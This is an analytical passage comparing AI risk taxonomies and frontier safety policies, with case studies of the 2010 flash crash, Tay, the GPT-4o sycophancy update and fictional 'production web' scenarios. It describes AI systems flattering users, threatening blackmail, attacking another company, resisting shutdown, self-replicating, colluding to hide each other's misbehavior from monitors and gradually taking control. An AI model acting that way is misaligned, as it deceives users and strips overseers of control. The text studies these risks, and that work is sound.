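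Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the same division in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test those safeguards, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

### Where rogue AI fits

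Rogue AI corresponds to the misalignment half of the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much of what the alignment evaluations should look for: goals that differ from the developer's, power-seeking, resistance to shutdown, and groups of AIs that work against human interests. They also list deception among the mechanisms of rogue AI, whereas Shevlane and colleagues count the skill of deceiving people as a capability, which a con artist could use even through an obedient model.

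A misaligned system can do extreme harm only if it is capable enough. The CoastRunners agent pursued the wrong goal, but it could only steer a boat in a video game. The rule therefore separates a harmful goal from the power to achieve it against people's resistance, which the phrase "rogue AI" combines.

Bengio's terrorist, who builds an autonomous system and orders it to kill, falls under misuse. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model resists a user who tries to turn it into an autonomous agent with harmful goals. This check helps if the terrorist starts with somebody else's model, but not much if the terrorist is the developer and doesn't intend to run the tests.

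### From test results to decisions

The tests are meant to inform decisions about training, deployment, transparency and security. OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 involved all four.

Before a large training run, developers can test earlier or smaller models to try to forecast the bigger one's dangerous capabilities, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results are worrying, Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers delay or pause, find out why the problem arose, and change the training method or train a weaker model. They also advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates.

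OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company cites early test results for Astra and an incident in which its AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. The test results alone might not have led to the pause.

Shevlane and colleagues recommend deploying a model in small releases that grow as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing should continue after release, because users find new applications and developers connect models to new tools. They add that a model may need testing even before the developer's own programmers use it, since it could insert subtle flaws into their code.

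OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. It had planned to initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further in November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

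Transparency includes reporting worrying results to other developers and regulators, and inviting criticism of a risk assessment before release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the day before. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted to be open about the possibility.

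With such openness, a competitor may learn that it has fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up. As one possible compromise, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other about alignment problems promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers defend against outsiders, their own staff and the model itself. They can isolate the model from other systems, monitor its behavior, require two people to approve changes to the infrastructure, and prepare to disable the model quickly. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. TASRA has no comparable set of precautions against a model that tries to escape.

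### What the scheme leaves out

Structural risk is one of two kinds of risk that Shevlane and colleagues exclude, because it depends heavily on factors outside the model. A test of TASRA's arrest-predicting algorithm would show that it makes good predictions, but a laboratory would have trouble reproducing what thousands of employers and police officers do with them.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also excludes harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, on the grounds that existing tests of accuracy and robustness already suit this problem. For example, a test for cyber-offense or self-proliferation would not have revealed the fault in the healthcare software that overlooked many Black patients. That software needed a better test of whether it measured medical need.

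Both exclusions concern causes, so some of the same outcomes stay in scope. A decline in public debate counts as extreme harm if a propagandist brings it about with a persuasive model. If it happens because many ordinary products compete for attention, it may be just as bad, but it is out of scope because the cause is structural.

The Uber crash is outside the scheme because the harm was small in scale and the car had no dangerous capability in the relevant sense. A capability test also would not have led an investigator to the engineers' choice to turn off the brake.

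These gaps arise partly because Shevlane and colleagues sort models. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the causes of harm, and Critch and Russell's TASRA sorts harms by the people whose actions caused them. A developer can therefore use Shevlane and colleagues' scheme to classify a model that has never hurt anyone, while TASRA starts from a harm.

After a disaster, an investigator can learn from a list of capabilities only what the model could have done, and still has to find out whether a person directed it and who should answer for the damage. A model can also have several dangerous capabilities at once, and its classification can change after an update.

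### Company thresholds in 2026

AI companies turned the general rule into written thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they plan to add protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development.

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023, four months after the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue,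 the world may end up less safe. Competitive pressure, which Shevlane and colleagues' tests do not cover, thus affects what a company promises to do about the results.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
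- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- People rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets and enough skill at independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress.

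The sabotage threshold is the closest to rogue AI. It depends on where a system is deployed as well as what it can do, so the same model could meet it inside a major AI company but not elsewhere.

The research threshold can apply without any particular model meeting it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

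OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a plausible and measurable path to severe harm that AI newly makes possible, and if that harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In August 2026, when early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level, the company said it would extend the framework. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model.

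OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its casualty threshold is lower than the 2023 proposal's, but political disruption no longer counts by itself. This makes it harder to justify tracking persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in the 2025 version, saying it did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found that argument unconvincing, though he agreed that society itself has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. OpenAI has since brought back manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control and explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

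Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. By September 2025 it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. It merges the misalignment and machine-learning research areas, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and adds "tracked" capability levels in some areas alongside the existing critical ones.

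Self-proliferation is perhaps the capability closest to the popular idea of a rogue AI. A nonprofit tested GPT-4 for it before the model's release in 2023, yet OpenAI lists it, under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", among five areas that need more research before the company tracks them fully. The definition covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and that breaks the law in ways that add up to severe harm. It applies whether the model was instructed to do this or acted on its own initiative.

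## The flash crash and the production web: harm from many systems at once

A capability test examines one model at a time, whereas TASRA's first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm that many systems or users can cause together. Critch and Russell cite a real example, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. They write that the interaction of trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the stock market in minutes, and that people were able to reverse the damage afterward.

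### Half an hour in May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on, or insure against, a move in the S&P 500 index of US shares. One contract was then worth about $50,000, and all trading was electronic, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account later that year. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds a separate study of the trading records.

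Prices had been falling for much of the day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an automated program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If other traders passed the same contracts back and forth more quickly, volume rose and the program sold faster, even with no new investors willing to buy.

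High-frequency traders, whose computers trade rapidly and seldom hold anything for long, bought some of the first contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000, and shortly before the low point they quickly sold about 2,000 of those while prices dropped further. At 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

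At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*. No economic news explained the fall or the absurd prices at which some shares briefly traded. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later, while a share of Apple sold for almost $100,000.

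### What the trading programs did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fastest traders behaved differently during the crash. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading over the previous three days, and classified the 16 most active intermediary accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts took part in about 34% of the trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. The researchers compared, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with prices, and found no significant change in that relationship as prices fell.

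The high-frequency traders' pattern was not very helpful to a market in trouble. A traditional market maker slows a fall by buying when others are selling, but these traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they dropped. They normally made 34% of the purchases in which a buyer accepts an existing offer, but almost 58% immediately before a price increase. No rule in the E-mini market obliged them to keep buying in a crisis, and with their small holdings they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts anyway.

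An inspector watching these accounts on 5 May would therefore have seen much the same behavior as on 6 May. However, the study's records covered only completed trades, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not see who withdrew their offers to buy, and the disappearance of those offers was a large part of the crash. Their paper is also not fully independent of the official account. The regulators based part of that account on an early draft of the paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

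Critch and Russell's remark that people stepped in and reversed the damage also needs some correction. Prices began to recover right after the five-second pause, which was automatic, though people had designed it in advance. Aldrich and colleagues are not certain that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large index fund were increasingly delayed during the crash, and that the recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system started marking them as late. Traders may have returned once they could tell which prices were out of date.

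People did intervene later that day, when the exchanges canceled trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. level. That rule did not help investors who had sold at half the 2:40 p.m. price. The SEC counted 286 securities with canceled trades.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house, pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the crash, which complicates the claim that nobody was primarily responsible for it. British police had arrested him in April 2015. The American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand.

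According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao modified an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program repriced these orders whenever the market moved, to keep them visible to other traders but a few steps away from any price at which someone would accept them. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts, as Hedgeweek reported from the court's findings. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders.

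Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a settlement the CFTC (2016) announced the same day, he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention, on top of four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times wrote that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

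The government alleged only that Sarao had contributed to an imbalance of orders, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. His program had withdrawn its orders by 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the market's orders millisecond by millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. They found that an excess of sell orders far from the current price had almost no effect on the price movements that followed, and concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They thought the large sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain it. Their paper was a draft written ten months before the guilty plea, but the plea does little to weaken their conclusion, because a defendant can admit what he did without knowing how thousands of other traders' programs reacted. The researchers leave open the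 possibility that some programs were monitoring for exactly the kind of order Sarao placed. Nobody outside the trading firms can inspect their code or run the day again to check.

Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it, and that a market so easily upset by one small trader would be alarmingly fragile. An investigator would still have to explain that fragility, which Sarao did not cause. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant. In both, the parts interact in complicated ways, and trouble spreads before anyone has time to step in.

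TASRA's questions give an odd answer when applied to Sarao alone. He was accountable for the modified program, so the answer to the first question is yes. The second question is whether he expected it to have a major impact on society. He presumably expected to make money from small price movements, so the analyst files the case under "bigger than expected" and never reaches the type for criminal weaponization, although Sarao was a criminal who meant to cheat other people. The mutual fund's selling program gets the same classification. Waddell & Reed, widely reported to be the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

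Diffusion of responsibility is still the best label for the crash as a whole, because the fall depended on a large sale, a badly chosen rule for carrying it out, fast traders who could hold only small positions, and a shortage of other buyers. Sarao's guilt is compatible with this, because he can be fully responsible for his crime and only slightly responsible for the crash. But Critch and Russell make the crash sound more like a product of algorithms alone than it was, since someone at the fund group decided to sell $4.1 billion of futures on a bad day for the market.

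The crash is also weak evidence about the much larger disasters in TASRA. It ended quickly, it did not threaten anyone's ability to run the economy, and the exchange where it started already had a safeguard. Kirilenko and colleagues do think such events may be part of a "new normal", and mention sudden price swings in US government bonds in October 2014.

### Two stories of feedback

Critch and Russell's fictional cases unfold over years. In the first, which they call self-fulfilling pessimism, employers ask an algorithm, "Is this person likely to be arrested in the next year?" Courts and regulators try to ban the practice on privacy grounds, but they have trouble making a case against using information that anyone can look up or buy.

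The harm comes from the loop between rejections, thefts and arrests. The algorithm could look more accurate as the damage grew, because its users help make its predictions come true. A regulator who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would miss the problem.

The second story, the production web, describes how all of humanity might lose power in a similar way. It has four stages.

**Companies automate their management.** Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing firms turn it into "management assistants" that read a company's accounts and messages and recommend profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and eventually it replaces some chief executives. One firm builds a version that can write software, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, machines can do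 almost any job more cheaply than people. Most people are better off at this point, because goods are cheap and many who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

**Automated companies prefer each other.** A fully automated company can negotiate and deliver faster than one that waits for human approval, so it gets more done with partners that are also automated. Companies that keep people in charge on principle can't match the prices, and almost all of them either automate completely or close. Nobody has to order this change or even want it, since each company is only trying to stay in business.

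Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with factories that can build nearly anything. Together they can supply everything they need without outside input. Their software learned its aims by imitating business leaders, and it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Those aims gave the companies a reason to treat people well while they needed human workers and customers, but they lose that reason once they can buy from and sell to one another.

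**People fail to agree on a shutdown.** Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing because there are no records a person could read. Even board members become unsure whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for food and other basic needs, and their facilities are well protected. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. The possible endings range from governments stopping the companies and facing decades of hardship, possibly with famine, to human extinction.

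The early stages are the most believable, because they rely on ordinary competition. Critch and Russell support the last stage by comparing it to the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. The comparison works for political influence, but oil companies still have human owners, workers and customers who can put pressure on them.

The story therefore depends most on its third stage, which is also the least well supported. Somebody presumably still owns shares in the automated companies. If a profitable company stopped benefiting its owners, they would have a strong reason to change its management, and governments could tax it or seize its land. The story works only if both are confused, divided or dependent for so long that they lose the chance to intervene. This could happen, but Critch and Russell illustrate it without showing that it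 is likely.

Comparing the production web with the flash crash makes the difficulty of the fourth stage clearer. One exchange handled all trading in the E-mini, and it had decided beforehand when to stop the market and for how long. The pause lasted five seconds. The production web spreads across industries and countries, so no single body could pause it, and a pause might leave people without food.

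### Where the three cases fall

| Case | TASRA | Hendrycks and colleagues' list | Extreme-risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Diffusion of responsibility | Closest to AI race | Structural, so out of scope |
| Self-fulfilling pessimism | Diffusion of responsibility | No clear place | Structural, so out of scope |
| Production web | Diffusion of responsibility | AI race, and later rogue AIs | Structural, though tests could flag some of the models |

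No single system has to be rogue in any of these cases. The fund's program sold futures as instructed, and its operators could have switched it off. The arrest predictor answers questions. In the production web, each management assistant may do what its company bought it to do.

Tests of individual models would help somewhat against the production web. Management software that can run a company would score highly on long-horizon planning, and the version that upgrades other software would count as capable of AI development, so a developer could restrict both. But the tests would not detect that automated companies had begun to trade mainly with each other, which is what people in the story most need to notice.

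Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly reply that their list already contains the production web. They define the AI race as competitive pressure to deploy AI unsafely even though this is in nobody's interest, which almost summarizes the story's second stage. Under that heading they discuss an automated economy, and they warn that natural selection among AI systems could end with humanity displaced. They also describe automated warfare in which an accident escalates before people can intervene, and the same reasoning applies to automated trading in the flash crash.

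Their rogue-AI category also covers the end of the production web story, when the automated companies are pursuing aims that endanger humanity and people can't stop them. The category includes a future in which people gradually hand control to groups of AIs and cannot take it back.

This reply is convincing for the production web, a danger that both lists cover, though Critch and Russell describe its steps more closely. It is less convincing for self-fulfilling pessimism, where nobody is malicious, no developer has an accident, and the predictor has no goals of its own. Competition isn't the cause either, since an employer with no rivals might still use a free tool to avoid hiring a thief. Hendrycks and colleagues might say that the outcome is unjust but not catastrophic, and so does not belong in their list. That is reasonable, but a reader who relied on the list would not look for such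 loops until they had grown very large.

TASRA's main addition is the practical point that auditing every company separately may not prevent harm for which no company is primarily responsible, so somebody has to monitor how the companies interact. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend regulation and international coordination, but mostly to slow a race. Even if a regulator ended the race completely, thousands of employers could still consult the same predictor.

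### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the slower kind of scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, even with no sudden leap in ability and no AI systems plotting to take power. One of them, David Krueger, had earlier worked with Critch on AI and human extinction.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because of deliberate influences, such as votes and consumer choices, and partly as a by-product of needing them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after the people they no longer need. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies, for example, depends less on its citizens'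 consent.

The paper goes further than the production web by including politics and culture as well as the economy, which helps answer the objection that governments would step in. Companies with a growing share of the wealth could lobby the government and influence what voters believe, so the institutions that should correct the economy might weaken at the same time.

One objection is that reliable AI would prevent most of this. If everyone had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough. An investor may understand that automation weakens citizens and still lose money by refusing to automate. Advice can make a collective problem easier to see, but people still have to agree on a solution and enforce it. Better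 AI might help with that too, for instance by making agreements easier to negotiate and check, so the objection still has some force.

Another objection is that the owners of automated companies might keep control of them. A small group of people would then become extremely powerful, but humanity as a whole would not have handed power to machines. The result could be just as bad for everyone else, but a country could respond with taxes or by giving citizens shares in the companies, neither of which would help if the owners themselves had lost control.

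Machines have replaced an enormous amount of human labor since the eighteenth century, while political rights expanded in many countries. AI could differ from earlier machines by replacing people's thinking as well as their physical work, leaving no new jobs in which people are needed. It is unclear whether AI will go that far, and the argument is much weaker if people remain necessary for even a modest share of important work.

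### Risks among AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) examine groups of AI systems more directly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They divide failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, they cooperate when people would prefer they didn't, for example by keeping prices high.

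The report also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures, networks that spread errors, and destabilizing dynamics, in which systems react to one another so strongly that a small disturbance grows. Destabilizing dynamics fit the flash crash well. An engineer can also address them more specifically than diffusion of responsibility, for example by limiting how quickly a program may respond to a jump in volume.

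Collusion could undermine the use of AI systems to monitor each other. Two models that each pass their own safety tests might still hide each other's misbehavior, so developers would have to test them together. But the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and a developer usually can't obtain its competitors' systems or predict which ones its own will meet. Small simulations can reveal a type of failure, but they provide little evidence of how often it would occur among millions of agents with real money and real customers.

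The multi-agent approach and TASRA's first type only partly overlap. Self-fulfilling pessimism needs only one algorithm, and the people using it create the loop. Conversely, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted in large numbers but had a single developer, so an analyst using TASRA would know whom to question first.

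## Tay and GPT-4o: products that turned out worse than their makers intended

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist messages. Hendrycks and colleagues open their rogue-AI section with Tay, as evidence that AI is hard to control. An analyst who follows them will look mainly at the machine, while one who uses TASRA's labels for Tay, "worse than expected" or perhaps criminal weaponization, will look at Microsoft and the people who talked to the bot.

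### Tay's day on Twitter

According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company already ran a chatbot called XiaoIce, which some 40 million people used in China. It wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture, and designed Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Before launch, the developers built in filters, ran studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested the bot. They expected it to improve by talking to more people.

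Within hours, Tay was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who exploited a vulnerability. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that Microsoft had described Tay's data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", and that these controls failed in less than 24 hours. On this reading, it is up to researchers to find better ways to control systems that learn. But Tay is a poor example of a rogue AI as their paper defines it, because the bot repeated what people had taught it rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and Microsoft easily switched it off. Tay shows that developers can badly mispredict how a learning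 system will behave, which is a much weaker claim than that they may be unable to stop one.

In the rogue-AI section, Hendrycks and colleagues also criticize Microsoft for continuing to rush products to market. They cite its Bing chatbot of February 2023, which tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife and told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and ruin him. They refer readers to their AI race category for the reasons behind this haste. Someone who only sees Tay filed under "rogue AI" may therefore miss the commercial pressure that the full list describes.

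Critch and Russell discuss Tay in a footnote to the story of the leaked hate speech, which is a case of "bigger than expected". They say Tay does not belong in that category because Microsoft released it deliberately and intended it to interact with all of society. Microsoft misjudged how the bot would behave. If the case is "worse than expected", Microsoft should have tested Tay against hostile users before the launch. If it is criminal weaponization, more of the blame falls on the attackers, and the remedy is software that they cannot misuse.

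Microsoft's apology supports both labels, since it describes an attack and accepts responsibility. Criminal weaponization is harder to defend because it requires creators who intend harm. Tay's users had not created it, although one could argue that people who talk to a bot that learns from conversation help to make it. It's also unclear whether teaching a chatbot to be offensive is a crime. "Worse than expected" is more useful here because Microsoft could have prevented Tay from learning from strangers, but nobody could have removed all the trolls from Twitter.

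### An email helper and a company that looks away

TASRA's story of the cynical email helper involves no attack on the product. A technology company with more than a billion users adds a feature that drafts email replies. Many users can't see the reasoning behind a draft, so the company adds a private explanation. In Critch and Russell's example, Julia invites the user to a party at 8:00. The helper drafts a friendly acceptance that asks whether 9:00 would be all right. It privately tells the user that they have plans with Kevin until 8:30 and that there is no need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

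The helper gets positive feedback whenever a user sends its suggestion. Users send more suggestions when the note makes them nervous, because the helper then seems to be guiding them through a delicate situation. It therefore learns to give more advice that leads people to keep secrets and worry about giving offense. Frank emails become rare, and people become easier to offend. Years pass before everyone notices. The makers then wish they had also asked users how they felt about their email, rather than only measuring how much they used the feature.

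The harmful A/B testing story begins with a similar fault. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. A fictional company called X-corp has automated this process to gain users. Its system learns to do this by getting people to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company isn't properly checking whether its product benefits anyone, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside nonprofit to conduct an audit. The auditors can't understand the testing system, which no regulation requires to be intelligible, and they find no fault.

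Both systems learn to make people depend on them. The email company is surprised by the result, so its case is "worse than expected". X-corp's managers have heard the warnings and carry on, so theirs is willful indifference. The email company's case would also become willful indifference if it discovered the pattern and kept the feature. Better measurements would help a company that had made an honest mistake, but X-corp would probably ignore them unless a regulator or a court forced it to act.

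The rogue-AI category explains how both systems could go wrong. Each is a case of proxy gaming, with usage as the proxy for benefit. Hendrycks and colleagues give a closely similar real example, in which YouTube and Facebook use AI to choose what people see. When the AI is maximizing time spent on the site, it often picks enraging or addictive material. This account explains the mechanism well, and it applies equally whether a company has no idea what its system is doing or has known for years.

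Elsewhere in their list, under organizational risks, Hendrycks and colleagues do write about companies that ignore warnings. In their story, a chief risk officer warns twice that a company's protections against hackers are too weak. The other executives reply that competitors do even less and that everything turned out fine last time. The officer resigns but cannot speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement. Terrorists later use the company's newest model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

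The executives in the story come close to willful indifference, but they seem to believe their own reassurances, so an analyst using TASRA might have to classify the story as "worse than expected." Hendrycks and colleagues draw practical lessons from it, such as making clear who has final responsibility for a decision. Their full list can therefore cover culpable neglect, but they treat neglect as a general weakness of organizations and don't classify each harm by whether the makers knew about it.

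### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

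OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and, late that night, changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the update for up to five days.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate responses. The signals can reflect whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

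Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback had probably made matters worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The email helper had much the same problem. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, and sending a draft shows that someone accepted it, but neither shows whether the person was better off a month later.

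Hendrycks and colleagues had described the general problem two years earlier. They wrote that people reward AI systems for saying what people believe is right, which can encourage a system to tell people what they want to hear.

In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. It relied on the favorable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

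### Why the capability list barely registers flattery

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked its most advanced models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or creating biological weapons. It tested answers on subjects like suicide and health too, but its tests for deception and false statements mostly tracked progress over time and did not directly block releases.

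These priorities resemble those of Shevlane and colleagues, and a developer who tested GPT-4o for their nine dangerous capabilities would probably have missed the problem as well. The closest capability is persuasion and manipulation, but flattery takes much less skill. A model that can't persuade a skeptic can still agree with a user's dangerous idea. Sycophancy is better described as a propensity, but it isn't among the five behaviors that Shevlane and colleagues want alignment evaluations to cover.

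The email helper would be just as hard to catch in a laboratory. A single suggestion to arrive at a party an hour late is harmless, and the damage comes from years of such advice to more than a billion people. Tay had no dangerous capability. In fairness, Shevlane and colleagues were concerned only with extreme harm. This becomes a problem when a company treats tests for extreme risks as its main reason to stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would also block launches over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even if its only evidence was testers' impressions.

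### How the lawsuits describe the company's fault

People have since sued OpenAI over deaths, delusions and other harms that they connect with ChatGPT. Most of these cases involve much more than the withdrawn update. In its *Case Update*, Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, attributes the harms in the coordinated California cases to GPT-4o as a product, which people used for far longer than five days.

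On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition to coordinate 12 such cases (*Order Re*, 2026). One was brought by the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The petition originally covered eight cases, all of which accuse OpenAI of selling an unreasonably dangerous product without adequate testing or warnings. The plaintiffs say the company designed ChatGPT to foster dependence, citing its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, heightened sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations.

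*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to manipulate users and keep them engaged. They also raise concerns about rogue agents and point to the attack on Hugging Face, over which California sued separately in November.

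OpenAI describes the flattery in the April update as an unintended result of combining several changes, which would make it "worse than expected". But the plaintiffs and the states describe sycophancy as part of a plan to hold people's attention. If they are right, and OpenAI also expected serious harm, the case counts as willful indifference.

Much of the legal argument falls between these types. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes its newest suits as negligence claims, which generally depend on whether a reasonably careful company would have acted differently. A design-defect claim may not require proof that the maker knew of the danger. TASRA classifies these harms only by what the creators expected, so a company that should have foreseen a harm falls under "worse than expected", together with one that could not have. This is a weakness in a taxonomy of accountability, which an analyst could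 fix by splitting the type according to whether reasonable testing would have revealed the problem.

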